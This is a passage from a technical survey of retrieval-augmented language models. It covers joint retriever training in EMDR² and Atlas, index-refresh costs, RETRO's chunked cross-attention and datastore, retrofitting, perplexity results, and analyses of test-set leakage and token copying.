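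EMDR² goes further and shows the reader 50 passages at once. Sachan, Reddy and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Training of Multi-Document Reader and Retriever*, use a reader that first encodes each passage separately and then attends to all of them while it writes the answer. This breaks REALM's formula, because the sum would have to run over every possible set of 50 passages out of 21 million. They replace it with an objective in two parts, where q is the question, a is the answer and z₁ to z₅₀ are the retrieved passages:

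log p(a | q, all 50 passages) + log [sum over k of SG(p(a | q, z_k)) × p(z_k | q)]

The left-hand part trains the reader on all 50 passages together. The right-hand part is REALM's marginal likelihood, which scores each passage separately. SG stands for stop-gradient, which makes the right-hand part update the retriever but not the reader. The retriever therefore gets the same updates r(z) as in REALM. This approximation doesn't reward the retriever for finding a passage that is useful only in combination with another.

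Sachan and colleagues refreshed their index every 500 steps, using 8 of their 16 GPUs to train the model and the other 8 to embed passages. Before training on Natural Questions, their retriever, which had learned without labels, put the answer in its top 50 passages for 66.4% of the development questions. After training, it did so for 86.3%. When they started instead from DPR, which had learned from labels, recall rose from 82.3% to the same 86.3%, so the labels did not improve the final recall.

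Joint training helps less when the fixed retriever it is compared with is already good. EMDR², which trains the retriever and reader together, reached 50.4% exact match. When Sachan and colleagues trained only the reader on the questions, exact match was about 12 points lower (38.5%) with the retriever that had learned without labels and about 3 points lower (47.3%) with DPR.

In *Atlas* (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), researchers at Meta and several universities built readers of up to 11 billion parameters that see 20 passages at once. Their retriever started as Contriever, a general-purpose retriever that learned from unlabelled text. They compared four training signals for it:

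- **Attention distillation** raises the scores of passages to which the reader attends most.
- **The EMDR² objective** is the right-hand part of the formula above.
- **Perplexity distillation** trains the retriever to match the answer probabilities alone, leaving out the retrieval probabilities. In the three-passage example, its targets would be 0.125, 0.75 and 0.125, compared with 0.20, 0.72 and 0.08 for REALM.
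- **Leave-one-out** measures how much harder the answer becomes to predict when one passage is missing, so it can credit passages that work together.

No signal was consistently best. After fine-tuning on 64 examples, average scores on three tasks ranged from 43.0 to 45.7, and with 1,024 examples from 49.6 to 51.4. Izacard and colleagues chose perplexity distillation, partly because it was more stable than the EMDR² objective. Sachan and colleagues had tried almost the same method a year earlier, but it scored lower than EMDR² on all three of their benchmarks, and training diverged on one of them. Neither paper establishes why the results differed.

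Atlas also suggests that pretraining the retriever may not always be worthwhile. With the retriever frozen during pretraining, Atlas scored 42.2 with 64 examples, slightly worse than the trained versions, and 51.1 with 1,024 examples, no worse than them. Izacard and colleagues conclude that pretraining mainly teaches the reader to use what it retrieves. In REALM's ablations, the retriever mattered more, probably because it started out weaker, with a recall of only 13.9% after training on the Inverse Cloze Task.

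Freezing the retriever during fine-tuning lowered Atlas's average score from 44.1 to 41.1 with 64 examples, and from 51.7 to 48.3 with 1,024. Training only the question encoder, as RAG does, recovered the loss with 64 examples (45.7) and most of it with 1,024 (51.0).

| System | How the retriever starts | Passages per example | Corpus | Index refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | Inverse Cloze Task, no labels | 8, read one at a time | 13 million passages | About every 500 steps in pretraining |
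| RAG | DPR, trained with labels | 5 or 10, read one at a time | 21 million | None |
| EMDR² | Inverse Cloze Task, then masked names, no labels | 50, read together | 21 million | Every 500 steps |
| Atlas | Contriever, no labels | 20, read together | 37 million from Wikipedia, plus web text in the final models | Every 1,000 steps in the comparisons, 2,500 in the final models |

### Why re-embedding keeps the corpus small

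Izacard and colleagues give a formula for the cost of refreshing the index, as a fraction of the computation that training needs anyway:

overhead = (N × P_retriever) ÷ (4 × B × K × P_reader × R)

Here N is the number of passages in the corpus, B the number of examples per step, K the number of passages per example and R the number of steps between refreshes. The two P's are parameter counts. The 4 is there because training on a passage takes about four times as much computation as just running the network on it. In the Atlas comparisons, the reader was 25 times larger than the retriever, B was 64 and K was 20. With 37 million passages and a refresh every 1,000 steps, the overhead is 37 million ÷ 128 million, or about 30%.

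The overhead grows in proportion to the corpus. RETRO's largest corpus has 28 billion entries, and with the other numbers unchanged, refreshing its index would take more than 200 times as much computation as training. Reducing the overhead to 30% would mean refreshing only once in about 700,000 steps, but Atlas's pretraining lasts 10,000. A larger reader lowers the overhead because it takes more computation to train. But even with a reader of 300 billion parameters, 100 times more than in the Atlas comparisons, refreshing would take about twice as much computation as training. RETRO's entries are shorter than Atlas's passages, which lowers these estimates somewhat but not enough to change the conclusion. Wang and colleagues, who put the corpora of REALM and Atlas at around a billion tokens and RETRO's at around a trillion, also call re-embedding impractical at the larger scale.

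Rebuilding the index takes a long time even for Wikipedia. In *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a retriever and reader on conversational questions over a corpus of 68,000 passages. Rebuilding the index every 100 steps took less than two minutes each time and raised the share of questions with the right passage ranked first from 40% to 49%. With 24 million Wikipedia passages, one rebuild took six hours on four GPUs. At the same frequency, rebuilding alone would have taken 50 days over a run of 20,000 steps. When they rebuilt every 2,000 to 5,000 steps instead, the improvement was marginal.

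Researchers have found several ways to reduce the computation needed to keep the index current. Atlas retrieves more passages than it needs from the old index, rescores them with the current retriever and keeps the best. In fine-tuning, rescoring 100 passages worked about as well as refreshing the whole index (44.7 against 44.1 with 64 examples, and 51.6 against 51.7 with 1,024). But it can't recover a passage that the old index ranks below the top 100, so the final models still refresh the index occasionally.

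Zhou and Chen (2025), in *Optimizing Retrieval for RAG via Reinforcement Learning*, use an index that can't go stale, because each entry lists the tokens that occur in the passage and doesn't depend on any weights. The question encoder learns to give a weight to every token in the vocabulary. The search returns the 20 passages that match best, and the current encoder scores them again. Zhou and Chen found that this trained a better retriever than rebuilding an ordinary embedding index three times during the run. They trained with one passage per question, so it is less clear how well the method suits readers like those of EMDR² and Atlas.

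Other methods prevent the stored embeddings from becoming outdated. *DEPT* (2026) adds a term to the training objective that keeps each passage's new embedding close to the stored one, so the trained question encoder can keep searching the original index. Feldman and colleagues train Co-LMLM's queries without searching an index and build the index once, after pretraining.

The same problem returns whenever the owner of a finished system replaces its embedding model. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) tests shortcuts for such upgrades. One translates the new model's queries into the old model's vector space. Across several pairs of old and new models, this beat the old model on only one pair, and by a negligible margin. Another keeps the old index in service and re-embeds passages gradually, as queries retrieve them. On one pair, it came very close to the new model's recall after re-embedding 26%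 of the corpus. It only postpones the remaining work, since a complete move to the new model still requires embedding every passage.

Borgeaud and colleagues avoided refreshes during training by keeping RETRO's retriever frozen.

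## RETRO, which reads retrieved text through a frozen search

Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind froze the BERT model that makes RETRO's search keys, so a piece of text keeps the same neighbours as the model trains. Training updates only the parts of RETRO that read the retrieved text.

Because the neighbours never change, the search can happen before training starts. RETRO searches once for every 64 tokens, so one training step of the smaller models, which covers 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens, needs 8,192 searches. Searching during training was too slow to keep up with the network, so Borgeaud and colleagues found the neighbours of all the training text in advance and saved them alongside the text.

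### What the datastore holds

The datastore has one entry for every chunk of 64 tokens in the corpus. Writing N for the chunk and F for the 64 tokens that follow it in its document, an entry consists of

- a key, BERT(N), which is the average of BERT's vectors for the tokens of N
- a value, [N, F], which is 128 tokens of text

For a new chunk C, the search looks for the keys with the smallest squared distance:

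d(C, N) = ‖BERT(C) − BERT(N)‖²

The key depends only on N, but F is the more useful half. If N resembles the text that the model has just read, F may resemble the text that comes next. One of the test documents is a Wikipedia article about the 2021 novel *Great Circle*, which editors wrote after Borgeaud and colleagues had collected their corpus. When the article reaches the book's reception, the search returns the reception passages of articles about other books, which mention reviews in *Publishers Weekly*. The *Great Circle* article also mentions *Publishers Weekly*, and retrieval made that name much easier to predict, though the neighbours can't supply the magazine's opinion of *Great Circle*.

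RETRO takes its training text and its datastore from the same collection, so the closest match to a training chunk would usually be the chunk itself. The continuation stored with it is the text the model has to predict. Borgeaud and colleagues therefore discard every neighbour that comes from the same document as the training sequence. This rule doesn't catch copies of the text in other documents.

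### Twelve tokens in three chunks

For example, a sequence of 12 tokens, x₁ to x₁₂, can be cut into three chunks of four, C₁, C₂ and C₃. The search finds two neighbours for each chunk. As in any GPT-style model, the model predicts x₅ from the vector at position 4, which summarises x₁ to x₄.

| Position | Predicts | Neighbours it attends to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | x₂ to x₄ | None |
| 4 to 7 | x₅ to x₈ | The two neighbours of C₁ |
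| 8 to 11 | x₉ to x₁₂ | The two neighbours of C₂ |
| 12 | x₁₃, if the text continues | The two neighbours of C₃ |

The groups run one position ahead of the chunks because a search needs a complete chunk. C₁ is complete at position 4, so position 4 is the first that can use C₁'s neighbours. If position 1 used them, the prediction of x₂ would depend on a search whose key already contained x₂.

Position 9 attends directly only to the neighbours of C₂, but it can also use information from the neighbours of C₁. Positions 4 to 7 have already taken in that information, and ordinary attention carries it forward to position 9.

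In general, with l chunks of m tokens, the log-likelihood of a sequence X is

L(X | θ, D) = sum over u = 1 to l and i = 1 to m of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, Ret(C₁), …, Ret(Cᵤ₋₁)), where t = (u − 1) × m + i

Here θ stands for the trained weights, D for the datastore and Ret(C) for the neighbours of chunk C. For the third token of the second chunk, u is 2, i is 3 and t is 7, so x₇ depends on x₁ to x₆ and on the neighbours of C₁. Every term depends only on earlier tokens and the neighbours retrieved with them, so RETRO is autoregressive, meaning it can write text one token at a time, and its scores can be compared with those of a plain GPT.

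In the real model, m is 64 and a sequence has 32 chunks. To write text, RETRO finishes a chunk, embeds it with BERT, searches for neighbours, and uses them to write the next 64 tokens. Borgeaud and colleagues gave the largest model the opening lines of *Hamlet*. Without retrieval, it invented dialogue and ended up repeating one line. With retrieval, the neighbours were copies of the scene, and the model continued the play with only a few mistakes.

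### Chunked cross-attention

The frozen BERT only finds the neighbours. A separate, trained encoder with two layers and about 19 million parameters then processes them. It attends in both directions, since each neighbour's full text is already available. It also attends to the query chunk, so it can encode the same neighbour differently for different queries.

The main network, or decoder, is a GPT-style Transformer in which some layers have an extra step. With ATTN for ordinary attention, FFW for the feed-forward step, H for the decoder's current vectors and E for the encoded neighbours, the two kinds of layer are

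ordinary layer: FFW(ATTN(H))

RETRO layer: FFW(CCA(ATTN(H), E))

CCA is chunked cross-attention. For the vector h at one position, it computes

CA(h, Y) = softmax(Y K Qᵀ h) Y V

Y has one row for each neighbour token this position may use, and K, Q and V are learned matrices. The formula scores every neighbour token against h, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and returns a weighted average. Three neighbour tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

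With two neighbours of 128 tokens, each position attends to 256 retrieved tokens. If attention were not restricted to one chunk's neighbours, positions near the end of a 2,048-token sequence would attend to almost 8,000.

RETRO's cross-attention also uses the alignment between the two texts. It treats the neighbour N and the chunk that retrieved it as starting at the same position, so the first token of F lines up with the first token of the next chunk.

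Borgeaud and colleagues tested these choices on a model of 247 million parameters, using C4, a collection of web pages:

| Version | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Full RETRO (cross-attention in layers 6, 9 and 12 of 12) | 0.822 |
| Encoder doesn't attend to the querying chunk | 0.829 |
| No position information in cross-attention | 0.826 |
| Encoder with six layers | 0.821 |
| Cross-attention in layer 6 only | 0.823 |
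| Cross-attention in every layer | 0.860 |
| Trained with one neighbour | 0.858 |
| Trained with four neighbours | 0.847 |
| Only F, the continuations | 0.895 |
| Only N, the matching chunks | 0.950 |
| No retrieval | 0.987 |

Using only the continuations gives 56% of the gain from retrieval, and using only the matching chunks gives 22%. Most of the other refinements make little difference. A single layer of cross-attention in the middle of the network works almost as well as three, but putting it in every layer makes the model clearly worse.

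### One key for every 64 tokens

The storage figures follow from the number of entries. kNN-LM stores 1,024 numbers for every token. At 4 bytes per number, a Wikipedia of 4 billion tokens needs

4 billion × 1,024 × 4 bytes ≈ 16 trillion bytes

which is the 15 terabytes that Borgeaud and colleagues report, if a terabyte means 2⁴⁰ bytes. RETRO cuts the same text into about 62 million chunks. Its 215 gigabytes work out at some 3,400 bytes per chunk, and a BERT vector of 768 numbers accounts for 3,072 of them. The full datastore has 1.75 trillion tokens and 28 billion entries, and its 93 terabytes come to about 3,300 bytes per entry.

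A RETRO entry is nearly as large as a kNN-LM entry, which takes 4,096 bytes, so almost all of the storage saving comes from RETRO having 64 times fewer entries. An uncompressed kNN-LM datastore for 1.75 trillion tokens would take about 7,000 terabytes.

Compression shrinks RETRO's keys as well. Wang and colleagues, who rebuilt RETRO at NVIDIA because DeepMind had not released its code, fit an index of 5.3 billion chunks in less than 400 gigabytes of memory, or at most 75 bytes per chunk. *RAGO* (2025), a study of how to run retrieval systems efficiently, models a datastore of 64 billion chunks. Compressed to 96 bytes each, the keys take up 5.6 terabytes and fit in the memory of 16 servers. Each query is compared with 0.1% of the keys, which still requires reading about 6 gigabytes.

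Building the index takes a lot of computation, but only once. *InstructRetro* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2023) extended NVIDIA's datastore to 1.2 trillion tokens, or 19 billion chunks. Embedding them with BERT took 3,054 GPU hours. Finding neighbours for 100 billion tokens of training text takes 1.6 billion searches. At 4 milliseconds each, these add up to 1,736 hours of machine time, which can be split across many machines.

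The same group measured how speed affects accuracy by searching for 10,000 chunks already in the datastore and checking whether each appeared among its own 2,000 nearest neighbours.

| Time per query | Chunk found |
|---|---|
| 21 ms | 100% |
| 6 ms | 96% |
| 4 ms | 93% |
| 2.5 ms | 88% |

RETRO uses the 4-millisecond setting. The test of this setting is lenient because an exact match is the easiest neighbour to find and the model reads only the top two. The share of the true best neighbours that reach the model is therefore probably lower than the test result.

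### Retrofitting a finished model

Developers can add retrieval to an existing language model without retraining it from scratch. Retrofitting freezes the model's weights, adds the encoder and cross-attention layers, and trains only those. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the new parts have about 550 million parameters, less than 10% of the total. Borgeaud and colleagues trained them on 6 million sequences, 3% as many as the original training had used, and the result performed close to a RETRO model trained from scratch. Switching off the new layers restores the original model.

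Borgeaud and colleagues also tried training the old weights along with the new ones. Freezing the old weights consistently worked better, and the unfrozen models became worse at predicting text without retrieval. *InstructRetro*, however, reports that unfreezing gave a lower perplexity in a model of 823 million parameters, and the NVIDIA group behind it went on to retrofit a 43-billion-parameter model that way. The results may differ because of the training recipe. The NVIDIA group trained on 100 billion further tokens, about eight times as many as Borgeaud and colleagues, and used a learning rate roughly ten times lower, which changes the old weights more gently. Neither paper tests this explanation.

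The new layers don't always learn to use their neighbours, either. In *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency*, Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann (2025) retrofitted a 345-million-parameter GPT model repeatedly, each time with a different cap on how many tokens a neighbour (including its continuation) could share with the chunk that retrieved it. Raising the cap barely changed perplexity until the cap passed 32. Above that, perplexity dropped sharply, and with enough training all the models with these higher caps reached about the same perplexity. They call these models "activated".

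The caps may not have perfectly isolated the effect of overlap. When too few of a chunk's 20 candidates fell under the cap, the model received zeros in place of the missing neighbours, so some models may also have had less retrieved text to use.

Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann then found a way to speed up activation. Each chunk has four pieces of retrieved text, two neighbours and two continuations, and they replaced one at random with a paraphrase of the chunk itself, written by Meta's Llama 3. The models reached their lowest perplexity after about 3,000 training steps instead of 5,000. The speedup is slightly odd, because a paraphrase of the text so far contains nothing about what comes next. Perhaps the paraphrase mainly teaches the new layers to attend to the retrieved text.

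### Searches that come too late

RETRO finds neighbours for each chunk by searching with the previous chunk. By the end of a chunk, its neighbours are based on text at least 64 tokens old, and they may be useless if the topic has changed.

The first chunk has no neighbours. Questions in common test sets are 6 to 42 tokens long, according to *RAGO*, so a typical question fits into the first chunk, and RETRO would start to answer it before searching for anything.

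Padding fixes this. For question answering, Borgeaud and colleagues put filler tokens before the question so that the prompt's last word, "answer:", falls at the end of the first chunk. Wang and colleagues generalize this into a rule they call left padding, which always puts filler on the left so that the text ends at a chunk boundary. They recommend it for longer prompts too, because the search then uses the most recent 64 tokens. When fine-tuning on question-answer pairs, they pad the question on the left and the answer on the right, so that the two fall in separate chunks and the search cannot use the answer.

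Left padding also makes it possible to search more often than once per chunk. After writing one token, the program can remove one filler token, shift the text and search again with the latest 64 tokens. This keeps the neighbours up to date, but searching takes longer. NVIDIA's figure of 4 milliseconds per query is an average over large batches, and a single query takes about 0.1 seconds. For a 200-token answer, searching after every token would take 20 seconds, while searching every 64 tokens would take about 0.4 seconds. Wang and colleagues let the user choose the interval, and suggest short ones for short answers and long ones for long passages.

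### Similar text isn't always useful text

RETRO chooses neighbours by similarity alone. Unlike REALM, it doesn't train its retriever on whether the neighbours helped the model's predictions. Its cross-attention can learn to ignore a useless neighbour, but training can't make the search return a better one.

Embedding distance is a fairly weak guide to how useful retrieved text is. *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023) compared a RETRO model's perplexity with and without retrieval, chunk by chunk. The gain correlated much more strongly with the number of tokens the neighbours shared with the text to be predicted than with embedding distance. *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023) describes an independent small-scale rebuild of RETRO and also traces most of the improvement to shared tokens.

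In principle, the retriever could learn what helps. Rubin and Berant (2023), in *Retrieval-Pretrained Transformer*, keep RETRO's chunked cross-attention but train the search. For each chunk c_q of a training document, a keyword search proposes 20 earlier chunks. It may use the words of the next chunk, c_t, because during training the next chunk is known. A separate language model then scores each candidate c_j, together with its continuation c_{j+1}:

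score(c_j) = log [ p(c_t | c_j, c_{j+1}, c_q) ÷ p(c_t | the two chunks before c_q, c_q) ]

The score is positive if the candidate makes the next chunk easier to predict than the text just before the query does. The retriever learns to rank the candidates by this score, and at test time it has to do so without seeing the next chunk.

This model had lower perplexity than a RETRO-style baseline on books, code and mathematical papers. But it retrieves only from earlier parts of the current document, which RETRO doesn't allow. During training it searches 16,384 tokens at a time, few enough to re-embed at every step, so the index stays up to date. The experiment shows that a retriever trained to find useful text can outperform one that selects text by similarity, but it doesn't solve the problem of re-embedding a trillion tokens.

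*Retrieval from Within* (2026) uses the frozen reader to choose which chunks to retrieve. A few trainable "retrieval tokens" follow the input, and a first pass through the decoder produces a query vector for each one. For every chunk, the method matches each query vector with the chunk's most similar token and combines these best matches into one score. The highest-scoring chunks then go to the same decoder for the answer, so the same cross-attention both ranks and reads the chunks. The drawback is needing a vector for every token in the candidate chunks, whereas RETRO saved most of its storage by not keeping one per token.

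### Retro-li and small datastores

Few people have a trillion tokens to search, and RETRO gained little from datastores of fewer than 100 billion tokens, as Rashiti, Karunaratne and colleagues (2024) point out in *RETRO-LI*. They tried to make retrieval work with 570,000 to 2.9 billion tokens. They reasoned that a small datastore has few entries close to any given query, so missing the best one does more damage.

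Retro-li adds RETRO's encoder and cross-attention to a GPT-2 model with 234 million parameters. Its keys come from SBERT, a version of BERT trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. Training adds random noise to the word embeddings of the retrieved text, so that the network does not depend too much on the exact neighbours.

The first comparison between BERT and SBERT, in which much of the network trained from scratch, gave erratic results. With three neighbours, perplexity on WikiText-103 averaged 22.6 with SBERT, 44.9 with BERT and 32.1 without retrieval. With five neighbours, SBERT did worse than BERT, averaging 35.1 against 28.9. SBERT was better in four of the five settings, but some runs got stuck before converging, so the three-run averages are weak evidence about any single setting.

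Like Borgeaud and colleagues, Rashiti and colleagues then trained only the cross-attention, 24 million parameters, on top of their best model without retrieval. This was much more stable, and perplexity fell from 20.62 to 19.60. Most of that gain came from the extra parameters and training rather than the retrieved text, since the same network still scored 19.74 when they replaced the neighbours with the input itself and hid the continuation.

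The retrieved text mattered more on some other kinds of writing. Rashiti and colleagues swapped in a datastore from the new field, such as 570,000 tokens of BBC news, without training the model further. On BBC articles, perplexity was 130.3 for the plain model, 129.2 for the retrieval model without neighbours and 127.7 for the retrieval model with them. Fine-tuning had a far larger effect. In a separate test, two passes over 84,000 tokens of BBC text cut the plain model's perplexity from 143.0 to 57.8, while the retrieval model's never fell below 65.3.

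Retro-li's datastore was small but still slow to search. Sixteen simultaneous searches of its 45 million chunks took about 0.9 seconds on a GPU, much slower per search than NVIDIA's index, which has more than 100 times as many chunks. Evidently, search speed depends more on how an index is compressed and clustered than on how many chunks it has.

Rashiti and colleagues propose using analog memory chips, which can compare a query with all the stored vectors at once but make small random errors. They simulated these errors by adding noise to the neighbours' embeddings at test time. With noise at up to five times the level measured on a recent chip, perplexity rose by less than 1%. Most of these tests add noise after an exact search has chosen the neighbours, so they don't show what would happen if a chip returned the wrong ones.

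## How much retrieval lowers perplexity, and why

Retro-li's small datastores lowered perplexity on WikiText-103 by about one point. RETRO, which could search up to 1.75 trillion tokens, lowered perplexity far more. Borgeaud and colleagues trained plain Transformers of four sizes and a matching RETRO model for each, then tested every pair on the same text. Each table cell lists the plain model's score first and RETRO's second.

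| Size of RETRO | C4 web pages (bits per byte) | Curation Corpus (bits per byte) | LAMBADA (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 172 million | 0.98 → 0.82 | 0.69 → 0.66 | 42% → 52% |
| 425 million | 0.92 → 0.77 | 0.63 → 0.61 | 51% → 60% |
| 1.5 billion | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.56 → 0.55 | 61% → 67% |
| 7.5 billion | 0.78 → 0.66 | 0.52 → 0.50 | 69% → 73% |

On C4, retrieval lowered bits per byte by 15% to 16% at every model size. The smallest RETRO model beat a 1.3-billion-parameter model without retrieval (0.82 against 0.84), and the second smallest beat a 7-billion-parameter one (0.77 against 0.78). Borgeaud and colleagues therefore compare the effect of retrieval to a roughly tenfold increase in parameters.

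Retrieval also improved results at every model size on LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word. Curation Corpus pairs news articles with summaries, and only the summaries are scored. Borgeaud and colleagues expected little gain on it because a summary contains only information from the article, which the model without retrieval already has in its context.

Most of the gain on C4 requires a very large datastore. With 4 billion tokens to search, the largest RETRO scored 0.78, the same as the plain model. Its score fell to 0.76 with 90 billion tokens, 0.74 with 360 billion, 0.71 with 900 billion and 0.66 with the full 1.75 trillion. The last step nearly doubled the datastore and produced about 40% of the total gain, whereas going from 90 to 180 billion tokens lowered the score by only 0.01. Returns that grow like this are unusual. They would be expected if a larger web collection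 holds more copies of the test pages, though these figures alone can't show that.

### Results on the Pile

The Pile is an open collection of many kinds of text. Borgeaud and colleagues tested their largest RETRO on 16 parts of it and compared the results with published scores for two much larger models without retrieval, Jurassic-1 (178 billion parameters) and Gopher (280 billion). RETRO beat Jurassic-1 on ten parts and Gopher on nine. These are six of the 16, in bits per byte:

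| Part of the Pile | Plain model, 7B | RETRO, 7.5B | Jurassic-1, 178B | Gopher, 280B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub code | 0.420 | 0.199 | 0.358 | 0.367 |
| Project Gutenberg books | 0.803 | 0.400 | 0.890 | 0.652 |
| PubMed Central papers | 0.588 | 0.419 | 0.579 | 0.512 |
| Web pages | 0.771 | 0.626 | 0.669 | 0.688 |
| US patents | 0.603 | 0.583 | 0.537 | 0.545 |
| Ubuntu chat logs | 1.200 | 1.178 | 0.857 | 1.081 |

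Retrieval halved the score on code and on old books, both of which circulate online in many copies. It made little difference on patents and chat logs. RETRO's lead over Jurassic-1 on books is only partly due to retrieval. The 7-billion-parameter model without retrieval was already ahead on books, probably because DeepMind's training data included them.

### NVIDIA's reproduction

The NVIDIA rebuild is the best independent check on these results. Wang and colleagues gave GPT and RETRO the same decoder, the same settings and the same number of training steps. They built the datastore from the whole training corpus of 330 billion tokens, so both kinds of model learned from the same information. Perplexity on held-out text was as follows:

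| Size | GPT | RETRO |
|---|---|---|
| 148 million | 17.76 | 12.99 |
| 410 million | 13.18 | 10.06 |
| 1.5 billion | 10.18 | 8.10 |
| 9.5 billion | Not reported | 6.72 |

The perplexity gap between models with and without retrieval narrowed from 4.8 points to 2.1 as the models grew. But retrieval reduced bits per token (the base-2 logarithm of perplexity) by 11% at the smallest size and 10% at 1.5 billion parameters. The proportional gain also hardly depends on size in DeepMind's results.

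NVIDIA's gain is equivalent to a smaller increase in parameters than DeepMind's tenfold, though. Its smallest RETRO did slightly better than a GPT 2.8 times its size, and the next smallest slightly better than one 3.7 times its size. The likely reason is NVIDIA's smaller datastore. When Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind limited theirs to 360 billion tokens, their smallest RETRO only matched a plain model about twice its size (both scored 0.92 on C4).

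### Why a perplexity of 3.92 is too good

RETRO's most striking result is on WikiText-103. Borgeaud and colleagues trained a plain Transformer on the benchmark's training text, retrofitted it with retrieval from Wikipedia, and then tested the same model with several datastores, including MassiveText, DeepMind's collection of web pages, books, news, Wikipedia articles and code.

| Datastore | Tokens | Test perplexity |
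|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.96 |
| 1% of MassiveText | 18 billion | 20.33 |
| Wikipedia | 4 billion | 18.97 |
| 10% of MassiveText | 179 billion | 14.95 |
| C4 | 174 billion | 10.23 |
| All of MassiveText | 1.8 trillion | 3.92 |

When it retrieved from Wikipedia, RETRO did about as well as kNN-LM on the same network (19.54), which is believable. A perplexity of 3.92 is implausibly low for encyclopedia articles that the model had supposedly never seen.

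Parts of the benchmark's test articles were in the datastore, even though Borgeaud and colleagues had tried to keep them out. They removed the test articles from their copy of Wikipedia and deleted any training document whose similarity to a test document was 0.8 or higher. They measured similarity by listing every run of 13 consecutive tokens in each document and dividing the number of runs the two documents shared by the number of distinct runs across both.

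This rule catches whole copies but misses many partial overlaps. Suppose a test article has 1,000 distinct runs, and a web page copies all of it and adds 500 runs of its own. The similarity is 1,000 ÷ 1,500, or 0.67, so the page stays in the datastore. Small edits can also let copies through, because changing one token changes every run that contains it, up to 13 of them. Borgeaud and colleagues show a WikiText-103 article whose second and third chunks match the retrieved text except for small differences in formatting.

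They attribute the low perplexity partly to this leakage. Rashiti and colleagues call leakage the main cause and say it is practically unavoidable with a datastore of that size.

The C4 figure is also somewhat suspect. With C4, perplexity was lower on the test articles (10.23) than on the validation articles (12.87), but with every other datastore in the table, and with no datastore, it was higher on the test articles. C4 may contain copies of some of the test articles.

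### Filtering out chunks that overlap with the corpus

Leakage helps any language model, since a model may have memorised the test text during training. It helps a retrieval model more, because the model can look the text up during the test. Borgeaud and colleagues therefore designed a filter to find out how much of RETRO's gain would survive without it:

1. Cut the test text into chunks of up to 64 tokens.
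2. For each chunk, retrieve its ten nearest neighbours from the training data, with their continuations.
3. Find the longest run of consecutive tokens that the chunk shares with any of them, and divide its length by the length of the chunk. This gives the overlap r.
4. Choose a limit α and compute bits per byte only on chunks whose overlap is no higher than α.

In symbols, with ℓ(C) for the model's loss on chunk C in bits and N(C) for the chunk's length in bytes,

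bpb(α) = [sum of ℓ(C) over chunks with r(C) ≤ α] ÷ [sum of N(C) over the same chunks]

At α = 1, the formula gives the ordinary score on the whole test set. The strictest limit was α = 0.125, which allows at most eight consecutive shared tokens in a 64-token chunk.

On C4 and WikiText-103, both plain models and RETRO scored better when more overlap was allowed, but RETRO improved more, as expected of a model that can copy. On Curation Corpus, which has almost no leakage, RETRO's advantage was the same at every overlap limit. RETRO still beat the plain models on all three datasets when overlap was limited to α = 0.125. Borgeaud and colleagues inferred that RETRO can generalise from its parameters and its datastore together, and that leakage explains only a modest fraction of its gains.

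### Sorting tokens by overlap

Norlund and colleagues suspected that a limit of eight tokens was too high. In *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, they asked which individual tokens retrieval makes easier to predict.

One study rebuilt RETRO with 425 million parameters and a datastore of 52 billion tokens from web pages, news, code, books and Wikipedia. It measured the loss on each validation token with retrieval and again with the cross-attention layers removed. Retrieval lowered the average loss by 11%, with the largest reduction on code (42%) and the smallest on Wikipedia (3%).

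Next, they sorted the tokens into groups. A token's group number is the length of the longest run of consecutive tokens that ends with that token and also appears in the neighbours RETRO was reading. Suppose each word is one token, a neighbour contains "Publishers Weekly wrote", and the test text reads "praise from Publishers Weekly". If neither "praise" nor "from" occurs anywhere in the neighbours, both go into group 0, "Publishers" goes into group 1, and "Weekly" goes into group 2.

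Nearly all of the gain was in groups 1 and above. In group 0, retrieval made some tokens easier to predict and others harder, and predictions were slightly worse overall. From group 3 upwards, hardly any tokens became harder to predict. The loss on group 5 was only 6% of the loss on group 0, which suggests that RETRO mostly copies after a few matching tokens. Norlund and colleagues concluded that RETRO's improvement comes "almost exclusively" from copying tokens out of the retrieved text.

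The small net loss makes sense because probabilities add up to 1. A model that gives more probability to words in its neighbours has to give less to other words. If RETRO copies the wrong word from a neighbour, and the right word isn't there, that mistake also shows up in group 0.

Norlund and colleagues admit several limits:

- Their model is one of the smaller sizes that DeepMind trained.
- Their datastore is about 2.5% as large as DeepMind's.
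- They couldn't afford to train a separate model without retrieval, so their baseline is RETRO with retrieval switched off, which had learned with retrieved text in front of it.

The baseline is probably the least of these problems, because DeepMind's RETRO models with retrieval switched off scored the same on C4 as plain models at all four sizes. The size of the datastore matters more. With a 36-billion-token datastore, DeepMind's 425-million-parameter model improved by only about 2% on C4, so Norlund and colleagues were studying RETRO at a scale where DeepMind had found little benefit. They argue that DeepMind's gain doesn't depend on model size, but it could still depend on datastore size. A larger datastore would certainly supply more copies, and it might also supply more useful text that isn't a copy.

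### What the two tests can show

The two results don't contradict each other, because the filter measures only the longest run of tokens that a chunk shares with its neighbours. A 64-token chunk made of eight runs of eight tokens, all present in the neighbours, would pass at the strictest limit. So would a chunk that shares only the name "Publishers Weekly", even if RETRO's whole gain on that chunk came from the name. The filtered results are good evidence that RETRO doesn't need long copied passages, but not that it does more than copy short ones.

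The filter compares each chunk with that chunk's own neighbours, but RETRO predicts a chunk from the neighbours of the previous chunk. The filter could therefore also miss a longer match in the text that RETRO used for the prediction.

Norlund and colleagues' test avoids both problems, but their definition of "copying" is broad. With two neighbours, RETRO reads 256 retrieved tokens, which will usually include common words, and it still has to choose the right token to predict well. Suppose a neighbour says that two countries "settled the border at a conference in Utrecht", and the test text says that "diplomats drew the new line in Utrecht". A model has to connect two quite different sentences to use the neighbour, yet "Utrecht" goes into group 2 alongside genuine copying. A gain on overlapping tokens could therefore involve a fair amount of interpreting the retrieved text.

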